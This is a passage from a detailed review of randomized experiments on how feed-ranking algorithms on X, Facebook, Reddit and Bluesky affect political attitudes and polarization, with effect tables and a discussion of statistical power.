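| Chosen priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which look alike. A lasting effect of ranking would produce this pattern, because all three of those groups had recently used the ranked feed. The effect would have to level off quickly, though, because people who had used ranking before the experiment, some presumably for years, were no further right than people who had used it for seven weeks. This counts against the idea that small effects like these keep adding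 up, although the groups differ in other ways too.

The chronological users had already been exposed to ranking, which is another difficulty for the theory. The ranked feed is the default, so they must have seen it at least briefly before switching, and many had probably used it for some time. If exposure has a lasting effect, it should already have affected them. Perhaps they switched before following many activists, or perhaps the 2023 ranker promoted different accounts from earlier versions. The experiment has no data on either possibility.

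Most importantly, participants had chosen their earlier feed themselves. The researchers randomized which feed people used during the experiment, so each effect is valid for the group it was measured in, but the comparison between the two effects isn't randomized. People who care what is in their feed might choose the chronological one and take in what they read, while everyone else keeps the default and scrolls past politics. Switching ranking on would then change opinions and switching it off would not, even if ranking had no lasting effect on anyone.

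Gauthier and colleagues raise this possibility, and Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo, who calls the study rigorous, repeats it in reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain. Among the differences the researchers could measure, chronological users were slightly older (51.6 against 50.1 years), more often college graduates (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). Reweighting each group to resemble the other left the results much the same. The effects also did not vary with users' likelihood of choosing the chronological feed, as predicted from their characteristics. These checks rule out a simple explanation based on age or education. But the two groups were so similar on these measures that reweighting could hardly have changed much, and it does not adjust for unmeasured traits such as wanting control over one's feed.

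Some descriptions of the study leave out this problem. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) reports that followed accounts explain the asymmetry, but the paper says only that they are "helping explain" it. Nature Asia reports that the effects on attitudes last after the algorithm is gone, and a commentary from the Australian university QUT reports that the new following patterns lasted after people switched back. Nobody switched ranking on and then off again during the experiment. The evidence for persistence comes from people who had used the ranked feed before July 2023. After seven weeks without it, they followed the same mix of accounts as people who had kept it. The researchers don't know which of those accounts people had found through the ranked feed.

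A third stage would have tested persistence directly. After the seven weeks, the researchers could have returned a random half of the users newly switched to the ranked feed to the chronological one, then surveyed everyone again later. Both halves would have started from the same choice of feed, so selection couldn't explain the result. If the users who went back kept their new opinions and still followed the new accounts, the effect would be persistent.

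## Experiments that reorder or rebuild the feed

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only X's two feeds, which differ in many ways at once. Other researchers have altered feeds themselves. Some use a browser extension to reorder, add or hide posts before they appear, and others write a ranking algorithm for a platform that accepts algorithms from outsiders. These methods matter because platforms rarely cooperate with experiments, as Joshua Tucker and Jennifer Allen point out in a commentary that CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) summarizes.

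### Intercepting the feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's server, receives them as a structured list and then displays them. An extension can catch this list and change it first. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to the technique from the team that ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe how that experiment handled each batch of posts:

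1. The extension intercepted about 35 posts, five of them advertisements, and sent the text to the researchers' server.
2. A small language model picked out the political posts, which took about half a second.
3. A larger model, GPT-3.5, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, such as whether it expressed dislike of opposing partisans.
4. The server changed the order of the posts according to the answers and returned the list, which the page displayed as usual.

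The first load took about three seconds longer than normal. Posts shown to the control group went through the same steps but came back in their original order, so the delay can't explain a difference between the groups.

Researchers can use this technique to change one kind of content and leave the rest in the platform's order. Switching to a chronological feed changes several kinds at once, so opposite effects on attitudes could cancel out, as may have happened on Facebook in 2020. If researchers move only hostile posts, they can more easily attribute a change in attitudes to hostility. But the result is a poor guide to the effects of abandoning engagement-based ranking, which would change many other things too.

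Like the extensions in the paired studies, these work only in desktop browsers, and they can reorder only posts the platform has already sent.

### More or less hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Science* in November 2025, as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They took their eight questions from earlier research on threats to democracy. GPT-3.5 checked whether a post expressed:

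- dislike of opposing partisans
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have contact with opposing partisans
- a biased evaluation of politicized facts

A post that met at least four of these counted as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity", or AAPA. The typical AAPA post was probably less extreme than the name sounds. Dislike, distrust, avoidance and biased evaluation tended to occur together, and a post with those four qualified even if it didn't mention violence or elections. The instructions for "biased evaluation" also covered messages that discuss a controversial issue from a political stance, which include a lot of ordinary campaigning. Before the intervention, AAPA posts made up a third of the political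 posts that participants saw and 10.6% of everything in the feed.

The 1,256 people who finished the study were Democrats and Republicans whose ranked feeds contained at least 5% political posts. The researchers recruited them in July and August 2024 for two experiments, each with its own control group. Each person had an unaltered feed for three days, and the treated groups then had an altered one for seven.

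In the experiment on reduced exposure (727 people), the server multiplied each AAPA post's position by its score and by ten, then moved the post down that many places. A post in third place that met four criteria therefore dropped 120 places. Participants saw 158 posts a day on average, so they rarely reached such a post. Their exposure to AAPA posts fell by 91.2%.

In the experiment on increased exposure (529 people), the server inserted an AAPA post at a random place in each batch. It drew these posts from the feeds of other participants with the same politics. Exposure rose by 23.1%. (Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* describes the feeds as containing the same posts in a different order, but that is true only of the other experiment.)

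These are the effects relative to each control group, all on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% intervals:

| Outcome | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
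| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Neither experiment changed how calm or excited participants felt. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, which asked about emotions over the previous week, so they were probably short-lived.

In the final survey, each effect on warmth has a p-value of about 0.035, which alone would be fairly weak evidence. But the two experiments had different participants, and their opposite treatments had opposite effects, as expected. Combining the two p-values by a standard method gives about 0.003. The content therefore probably affected people's feelings, though it is less certain that the shift was as large as two points.

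The researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting shifts of 2 to 2.5 points. The published intervals imply standard errors of 1.0 and 1.2 points, which would make that chance slightly above 50%. Statistically significant estimates from experiments with so little power tend to be too large.

The two treatments also changed the feed by very different amounts, yet they shifted warmth by similar amounts. If 10.6% of 158 daily posts were AAPA, a typical participant would see about 17 AAPA posts a day. The first treatment removed about 15 of these, while the second added about four. Perhaps each added post had more effect because the server chose it from the 100 highest-scoring candidates. Or the true effects may differ, since both intervals are wide.

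Moving hostile posts down would also reduce the political share of the feed, from 32% to about 25%, if other posts filled the gaps in their usual proportions. Some of the extra warmth might therefore come from seeing less politics rather than less hostility. The increased-exposure experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, because it added political posts.

Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About three quarters said the extension had not affected their experience of X. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict from participants' comments whether they were in a treatment or control group, and it did no better than chance.

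Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift to about three years of rising animosity in the United States. The comparison conveys the shift's size, but a seven-day treatment followed by a survey the next day can't show whether the shift lasts. They also measured warmth only towards the other party, not towards the participant's own. In Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, Allen and Tucker caution against generalizing across platforms and years.

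Nor does the experiment measure how much hostility X's ranking adds, since it had no unranked feed for comparison.

### Hiding toxic posts

If hostile posts keep people on a platform, removing them could cost the company money, but the preprint gives no clear evidence that hostility keeps people scrolling. People with reduced exposure to hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in their control group. People with increased exposure also spent less time than their control group (41.3 minutes against 44.4). The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, but neither difference was statistically significant in the preprint.

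A longer experiment did find such a loss. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The experiment had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers that describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile. Such content need not be political. In a 2023 draft of the paper, 6.6% of the content shown to users met the researchers' definition of toxic.

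According to the version accepted by the *American Economic Review*, hiding toxic posts led people to spend less time on the three platforms, view less content and see fewer advertisements. They turned instead to social media that the extension didn't alter. A separate survey experiment suggested that this happened because toxic posts make people curious. The researchers conclude that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement.

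The trade-off may be smaller for a platform than for an extension, because a platform could replace a hidden post instead of leaving the user with less to read. But users moved to other sites, which suggests that the lost time was worth something to the companies.

Participants also wrote less toxic content when they saw less of it. This matters for other users too, because their feeds include participants' comments.

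In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of a similar extension for six weeks, in two waves. Hiding toxic content raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 SD, possibly because people felt lonelier. The result is surprising and the sample is fairly small, so the finding needs replication.

### Five rankings on three platforms

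*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest extension experiment, tested whether rankings designed by researchers could reduce polarization without driving users away. Other researchers submitted ranking algorithms to a competition, and a panel of judges evaluated them. The team selected three and added two of its own. An extension then ran the rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Each treated participant saw one of the five rankings on all three platforms.

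| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Users | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts with traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | Lower, n.s. |
| Bridging, less toxicity | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | 1,400 | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | 1,391 | Lower, n.s. |
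| Diverse approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | 1,433 | Lower, n.s. |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 news sources, up to 15% of the feed | 1,444 | −0.044 SD |

The control group had 2,729 people. (The groups add up to 9,709, although the paper gives the total as 9,386.)

These treatments changed much more of the feed than the one on X. The two bridging rankings moved the average post by about 30% of the length of a batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50. The other three brought in posts that the platform had not selected for that user. These larger changes make it harder to tell which change in content caused an effect, but the rankings are closer to something a platform might use.

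Software again judged the posts. For diverse approval, the language model GPT-4o mini rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and an average Democrat. A post needed at least a 3 for both groups to qualify. The researchers didn't systematically check these ratings against real people's opinions, so the weak result may reflect poor predictions rather than a bad idea. Google's Jigsaw unit supplied the classifiers for the two bridging rankings and helped pay for those two arms.

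To estimate the effects, Stray and colleagues compared how much each group changed:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $T$ and $C$ are the average outcomes in the treated and control groups. Suppose the gap between warmth towards one's own party and the other is 50 points in both groups in August. By January it has risen to 53 in the control group and 51.5 in the treated group. The effect is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 points, even though the treated group has also become more polarized. (The real model adds controls, and allows for people starting treatment on different dates.)

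The five rankings reduced the index of affective polarization by an average of 0.027 SD (p < 0.05). The index combines feelings towards the parties with how comfortable people are having friends from each one. The gap between treated participants' feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points. They felt warmer towards the other side but also cooler towards their own, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

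All five estimates pointed towards less polarization. Moving toxic posts down as well as bridging posts up seemed to work better than only moving bridging posts up, but the difference was not significant. The news ranking had the largest estimated effect on polarization. Its designers had meant it to increase news knowledge, but it produced no detectable increase.

### Three outcomes out of ten

The plan named ten main outcomes, and three of them moved: affective polarization, people's experiences on the platforms, and time spent there. The researchers found no significant effect on mental health, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other side or political knowledge. (General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but that was a secondary outcome.)

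If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, three or more would reach the 5% level only about 1% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all three results, though it could more plausibly explain any one of them. A strict correction for ten tests requires p < 0.005. The polarization result probably misses that threshold, because the paper reports it only as p < 0.05 and marks stronger results as p < 0.01. But four of the five rankings were designed to change affective polarization, so that result deserves more weight than one picked out afterwards.

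The index of positive experiences fell by 0.038 SD, a larger change than in polarization. The index covers experiences such as making meaningful connections, learning something useful and seeing content that is bad for the world. The drop came mainly from the added-news ranking (−0.068) and the stereotype ranking (−0.064). Adding news therefore reduced polarization but made the platforms less pleasant, while the bridging ranking that also demoted toxic posts did not significantly lower the index.

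The changes in time spent were small. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers argue that a ranking can be better for society without reducing engagement on a platform. The result for X supports this, since replacing parts of the company's own ranking raised the time people spent there, but the result for Facebook doesn't.

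The biggest weakness is how many people left. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final one. The researchers had hoped for up to 12,000. The loss in the first week can't favor one ranking over another, because everybody had an unaltered feed for at least the first 14 days. (During those two weeks, the researchers gradually slowed everyone's feed, so that the delay wouldn't come as a shock.)

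Later losses are more worrying because they could have been selective. Stray and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in who left, which makes serious bias less likely. But an effect of 0.027 SD is so small that even a slight imbalance could matter.

The team also departed from its registered plan in several places. It combined two planned outcomes into the single index of experiences and dropped a "nuance" score that mostly measured comment length. A software fault on Facebook prevented it from calculating engagement per post viewed. The plan also did not specify exactly how to combine the questions about feelings and friendships, which matters more for the main result. The method the team used is standard, but another reasonable choice might have moved a result this close to the threshold.

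The true effect on a platform's users could be larger. The extension changed only desktop feeds, and participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, so many presumably kept seeing the ordinary ranking on their phones. It also didn't change the feeds of people outside the experiment. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which content spreads, and that this gradually changes the content available. A few thousand volunteers across three platforms are too few to give journalists or politicians a reason to change what they post.

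The organizers go further in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* and describe the effects of an algorithm change as permanent and potentially compounding. The data don't establish that. People answered the final survey about three to four months after the rankings started, while the extension was still running. The effect might last as long as the ranking does, but the experiment didn't survey people after the rankings ended and couldn't observe a platform-wide change.

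### Custom feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a platform similar to X, lets users choose feeds that outsiders have built, so researchers don't have to intercept the platform's own feed. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that this allows independent researchers to change working parts of a live platform, including its recommendation system, which they can't do on X or Facebook.

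William Brady, who led the studies of moral contagion, and his colleagues used this opening to run an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). One feed was chronological, and another ranked posts by predicted engagement to imitate the large platforms. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the extreme users who post the most.

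Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed increased the moral outrage and political content people saw by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% may apply mainly to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts used political language. If a chronological feed had a similar share, say 25 political posts per 100, a 57.3% increase would bring it to about 39.

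This experiment gives unusually direct evidence of what ranking adds to exposure, because the researchers wrote the algorithm and assigned it at random. But the evidence applies to their imitation of an engagement-based ranker, not to the rankers X and Meta run, which learn from far more data and include other adjustments.

The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, but the two university descriptions of how it worked disagree. Northwestern's describes a feed that made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight describes one that only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts, regardless of what they posted. If the algorithm demoted toxic posts directly, the drop in toxicity mostly shows that it worked as designed. If it demoted only the loudest accounts, the drop is evidence that a small number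 of accounts produce much of the toxicity.

Participants with the engagement-based feed also overestimated how much their network disliked the other party, particularly after the election. They were less accurate in estimating how acceptable others found toxic posts, but again the accounts conflict. Kellogg Insight reports that they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting. Northwestern instead quotes Brady as saying that they underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg's version is probably right, because both accounts call the result unexpected or curious, and seeing more toxic posts would be expected to make toxicity look normal.

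Despite these changes in perception, participants with the engagement-based feed didn't post, like or share significantly differently from the others, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or moral-emotional posts. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. Enjoyment is a different measure from time spent, which fell when an extension hid toxic posts.

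Bluesky's users lean left, so many participants were probably judging a network that mostly shared their politics. Participants could also believe that their network hated the other party without hating it themselves. The researchers surveyed them about partisan animosity every week, but the two accounts of the study report effects on the animosity people perceived in others and give no result for their own feelings towards the other party.

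## Why the experiments themselves disagree and how far they generalize

Random assignment removes the selection problems of the observational studies, but the experiments still seem to disagree. The table below compares the main ones. Meta and its academic partners ran the 2020 experiments, Gauthier and colleagues ran the 2023 experiments, Piccardi and colleagues ran the summer 2024 experiments, and Stray and colleagues ran the one on three platforms.

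| Platform, year | Assigned feed | Comparison feed | Duration | Change in exposure | Attitude outcome | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological | Usual ranking | 3 months | On Facebook, political posts +15%, uncivil posts −43% | Affective polarization, issue positions | Not significant |
| Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | Usual ranking | 3 months | Political news cut by more than half | Affective polarization, political opinions | Not significant |
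| Facebook, 2020 | Like-minded sources demoted | Usual ranking | 3 months | Like-minded posts from 53.7% to 36.2% | Eight measures, including affective polarization | Seven of eight within ±0.03 SD |
| X, 2023 | Ranked | Chronological | 7 weeks | Conservative posts +2.9 per 100 | Opinions on policy and news | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) |
| | | | | | Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD (−0.04 to 0.03) |
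| X, 2023 | Chronological | Ranked | 7 weeks | Conservative posts −2.9 per 100 | Opinions on policy and news | +0.02 SD (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| | | | | | Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | Usual ranking | 7 days | Hostile posts −91% | Warmth towards the other party | +2.11 points (0.15 to 4.06) |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts added | Usual ranking | 7 days | Hostile posts +23% | Warmth towards the other party | −2.48 points (−4.79 to −0.17) |
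| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five redesigned rankings | Usual ranking | 3 to 4 months | Varied by ranking | Affective polarization | −0.027 SD (−0.051 to −0.003) |

(Positive numbers mean a shift to the right for opinions and more polarization for affective polarization. Some of the intervals are calculated from published standard errors or p-values.)

### What each experiment changed

Moving hostile posts up or down changed how people felt about the other party, while chronological feeds did not. One possible reason is that the other treatments removed much less hostility. In the like-minded experiment, Nyhan and colleagues reduced uncivil posts by only 1.24 a day. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15 hostile posts a day and raised warmth towards the other party by 2.11 points, or about 0.14 points per daily post removed. At that rate, removing 1.24 posts a day would raise warmth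 by 0.17 points. If warmth has a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 0.007 standard deviations, too small for any of these experiments to detect.

Facebook's chronological feed removed perhaps five uncivil posts a day, if participants normally saw about as many posts as those in the like-minded experiment. At the same rate, that would produce an effect of about 0.7 points, or 0.03 SD, which even an experiment with 23,000 people could miss.

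The experiment that added about four hostile posts a day to X feeds lowered warmth by 2.48 points, or about 0.6 points per daily post, which is a much higher rate. If that rate applied on Facebook, the chronological feed should have raised warmth by about 3 points (0.12 SD), and Meta's surveys would almost certainly have detected it. So differences in the amount of hostility can reconcile the results only if the lower rate is closer to the truth. The comparison is rough because Meta's software flagged uncivil language, while the software on X flagged partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes.

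Experiments with other kinds of content give mixed results too. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* notes that large field experiments have found both decreases and increases in polarization after interventions such as showing people more content from the other party. The decrease may refer to Levy's 2021 experiment, which asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side. Stray and colleagues report its effect as 0.96 points, or 0.03 SD. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment with 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or views of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements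 targeted the party's own supporters, so removing them took away few attempts to change anyone's mind.

### Opinions and feelings

The 2023 experiment on X gives the clearest evidence that the choice of outcome matters, because it asked the same participants about both their political opinions and their feelings about the parties. Switching on the algorithmic ranking changed their opinions on policy and the news but had no detectable effect on their feelings about the parties. Gauthier and colleagues had expected opinions on current events to be less rigid than those feelings. Many people had presumably held their view of the Democratic Party for decades, but prosecutors first charged Trump with a crime in 2023, so opinions about the charges were recent.

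This can't explain every difference between the studies. Meta's experiments also measured issue positions and found no change, while the experiments that targeted hostile content did change feelings about the parties. The 2023 treatment may have added too little hostility to change those feelings. Milli and colleagues found about three extra hostile tweets per 100 in Twitter's ranked feed that February, or about five a day for someone who sees 158 posts daily, the average in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. At the lower rate above, the effect would be 0.7 points, or 0.03 SD, at the edge of the interval in the table.

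Some of the apparent agreement between studies also depends on treating different measures as the same. The 2.1-point effect on X is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5-point effect that Stray and colleagues report is a change in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. Stray and colleagues describe the two effects as similar and suggest that the results may be replicable. But part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, so the change in warmth towards the other party was smaller than 1.5 points.

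The 1.5-point change is also not statistically significant at the 5% level (estimate −1.48, standard error 0.786, 95% interval about −3.0 to 0.1). Only the index that combines this measure with questions about having friends from each party shows a significant change.

Ranking may affect other outcomes differently. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which personalized engagement-based ranking tended to produce less accurate beliefs and less consensus, even though users viewed those feeds positively. The like-minded experiment measured belief in false claims and found no measurable effect, but most attitude measures in the table cover opinions and feelings, not accuracy.

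### Platform, period and direction

Most of the positive results come from X and most of the null results from Facebook, so differences between the platforms may explain the disagreement. X is more political, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results depend on the preferences of X's owner. But Levy's experiment found that people's feelings about the parties can change on Facebook too.

Stray and colleagues' data allow a weak test of which platform drove the effect on polarization. When they excluded everyone who had used X on a desktop in the two weeks before treatment, the estimate fell from −0.027 to −0.015 SD and was no longer significant, which might mean that most of the effect came from X. However, when they excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate stayed at −0.027. With standard errors of about 0.015, these estimates are too imprecise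 to show which platform mattered.

The effect of the period is even harder to test because no team has repeated the same treatment in another year. Stray and colleagues found their small effect during the 2024 presidential campaign and its aftermath, so a campaign doesn't seem to make such effects impossible, even though a common explanation for Meta's null results is that a campaign outweighs any effect of the feed.

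Whether an experiment turned ranking on or off explains one conflict well. Meta turned ranking off and found no change in opinions, and Gauthier and colleagues got the same result when they turned it off on X. They also turned ranking on, which Meta did not test, and opinions changed only in that case, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through ranking.

The direction of the change doesn't explain the results for feelings toward the parties, though. Switching X's ranking on didn't change those feelings either, and in the 2024 experiments, adding and removing hostile posts had effects of similar size in opposite directions.

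### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant effect when there really is one. Researchers usually aim for 80% power in a test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is then

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

Here $\delta$ is the true effect in SD units, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcome and a baseline measure of the same attitude, or zero if there is no baseline. A baseline helps because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed between people.

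Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD with no baseline measure requires $n$ = 2 × 7.85 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. If the baseline measure correlates 0.8 with the outcome, $1-\rho^2$ is 0.36, and about 6,300 per group are enough.

| True effect | People per group, no baseline | People per group, baseline correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,090 | 390 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 2,260 |
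| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 14,100 |

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 times its standard error. Nyhan and colleagues report this as 0.019 SD for affective polarization, though that figure probably applies to their sample, and their weighted estimates for all Facebook users are less precise. For Stray and colleagues' pooled estimate, it is 0.034 SD. In the 2023 experiment on X, it is 0.05 SD for feelings toward the parties but 0.12 SD for opinions when switching ranking on, partly because the first survey didn't include the opinion questions.

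How large an effect a null result can rule out therefore depends on the experiment. Meta's like-minded experiment is good evidence that its treatment had no effect as large as 0.1 SD. The null result for party feelings on X is weaker evidence, because if switching ranking on had really increased affective polarization by 0.03 SD, that experiment would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. "No detectable effect" accurately describes both results, but it's easy to misread as "no effect".

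A significant result from a small sample, by contrast, tends to overstate the effect, because only large estimates can reach significance. For opinions on X, the standard error was 0.043 SD, so an estimate had to be at least 0.084 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the experiment would have had about a 20% chance of a significant result, and any such result would have overstated the effect by at least two thirds. The actual estimate of 0.12 SD has a p-value of 0.004, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but a larger replication would probably find a smaller effect.

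The studies' results on affective polarization conflict much less than their headlines do. A reduction of 0.03 SD from a carefully designed ranking is compatible with Meta's null results, which came from different treatments, and with the wide intervals from the 2024 experiments on X. The data give little reason to think that one study must be wrong, though they don't show that the effects are all equal.

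Whether an effect of 0.03 SD matters depends on what it is compared with. The party gap in Stray and colleagues' sample had an SD of 35 points, so 0.03 SD is about one point. Stray and colleagues compare their effect of 1.5 points with a long-run increase in American polarization of about 0.6 points a year. They also cite a meta-analysis in which other attempts to reduce polarization had an average effect of 5.4 points, but those were mostly one-off exercises, whereas a ranking can keep running.

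### Leaving a platform altogether

Some researchers have left a platform's feed unchanged and paid people to stop using the platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had participants deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation reduced an index of political polarization, as Gauthier and colleagues note. The index fell mainly because views on policy issues became less polarized, while affective polarization did not change significantly. Participants also knew less about the news.

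In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale by having participants leave one of the two platforms for six weeks. Leaving Facebook may have reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. The estimated effects on issue and affective polarization were close to zero.

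Gauthier and colleagues suggest that followed accounts could explain why leaving a platform has political effects but turning off its ranking doesn't. People who switch to a chronological feed still see posts from those accounts, but people who leave the platform don't. The 2018 result fits this explanation, but the 2020 result fits it less well. If followed accounts had been keeping people polarized, six weeks without them should have had some effect, unless the campaign reached everyone through other channels.

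Leaving a platform removes friends' photos, local groups, news and advertisements along with the ranking, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking. Participants also fill the time with something else, perhaps television, and their friends stay on the platform and keep talking about what they see there. Because participants agreed to give up Facebook for money, they may be less attached to it than most users. The results are more useful as a rough check on how large the effect of ranking could be. If removing all of Facebook for six weeks barely changed polarization in 2020, removing only its ranking for a similar time probably wouldn't have changed it much either.

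### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable, but not representative of all users. More than 250,000 people started Stray and colleagues' screening process, and 9,386 (3.7%) ended up in the sample. Suppose a ranking reduces polarization by 0.03 SD among people who would join such a study and by 0.01 SD among everyone else. The experiment would find 0.03, which is correct for its participants, but the population average would be about 0.011. Gauthier and colleagues studied active users, two thirds of whom used X daily, and expect smaller effects on people who rarely open it.

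Browser extensions also reach only part of what their users see. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on Facebook, X and Reddit combined, while about half of the participants reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media. These self-reports are unreliable and include other platforms, but the rankings may have altered only a tenth of what some participants saw.

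The effect probably doesn't grow in proportion to the time treated, though some increase is plausible. Multiplying 0.027 SD by ten would give 0.27 SD, far larger than anything else in the table, and Meta found nothing close to that when it changed people's feeds in the app as well.

Dropout after assignment can undo the benefits of randomization. About 83% of the eligible participants in Meta's like-minded experiment completed at least one survey after the election, but only 22% of the people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension answered the final one. In the sample Stray and colleagues analyzed, treated participants were 0.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to complete a later survey, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so dropout rates were about equal. Different kinds of people could still have left each group. But the analysis compares each person with their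 own earlier answers, so dropout would bias the result only if one group lost more people whose feelings were about to change, not just more partisan people.

Participants may also replace the content a treatment removes with similar content from elsewhere. In 2020, participants given a chronological feed spent some of the time this freed up on other apps, which might have replaced the political content they lost. Nyhan and colleagues checked for similar substitution in their own experiment and ruled out a change of more than 0.07 SD in reported use of like-minded news outlets outside Facebook. Substitution is therefore an unlikely explanation for their null result, although people don't report very accurately which outlets they use.

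Treatments may change during a study, as they did when Meta took emergency measures in 2020. Gauthier and colleagues warn that platforms can alter an algorithm without researchers knowing. Researchers' own rankings can change too. Three of Stray and colleagues' five rankings didn't start on Facebook until October 21, 2024, about a week before the pre-election survey began. A fault then left the stereotype ranking showing old posts from about January 12 to 28, which covered most of the final survey period. These problems probably weakened the estimated effects by an unknown amount.

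### When everyone's feed changes

All of the experiments in the table changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same. The like-minded experiment treated about 11,700 of the 231 million monthly users Facebook then had in the United States. That is about one user in 20,000, too few to give anyone a reason to post differently.

Let $Y(a, b)$ be a user's attitude when that user has feed $a$ and everyone else has feed $b$. The effect of changing the whole platform then has two parts:

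$$Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{old}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{what experiments estimate}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{effect of everyone else's change}}$$

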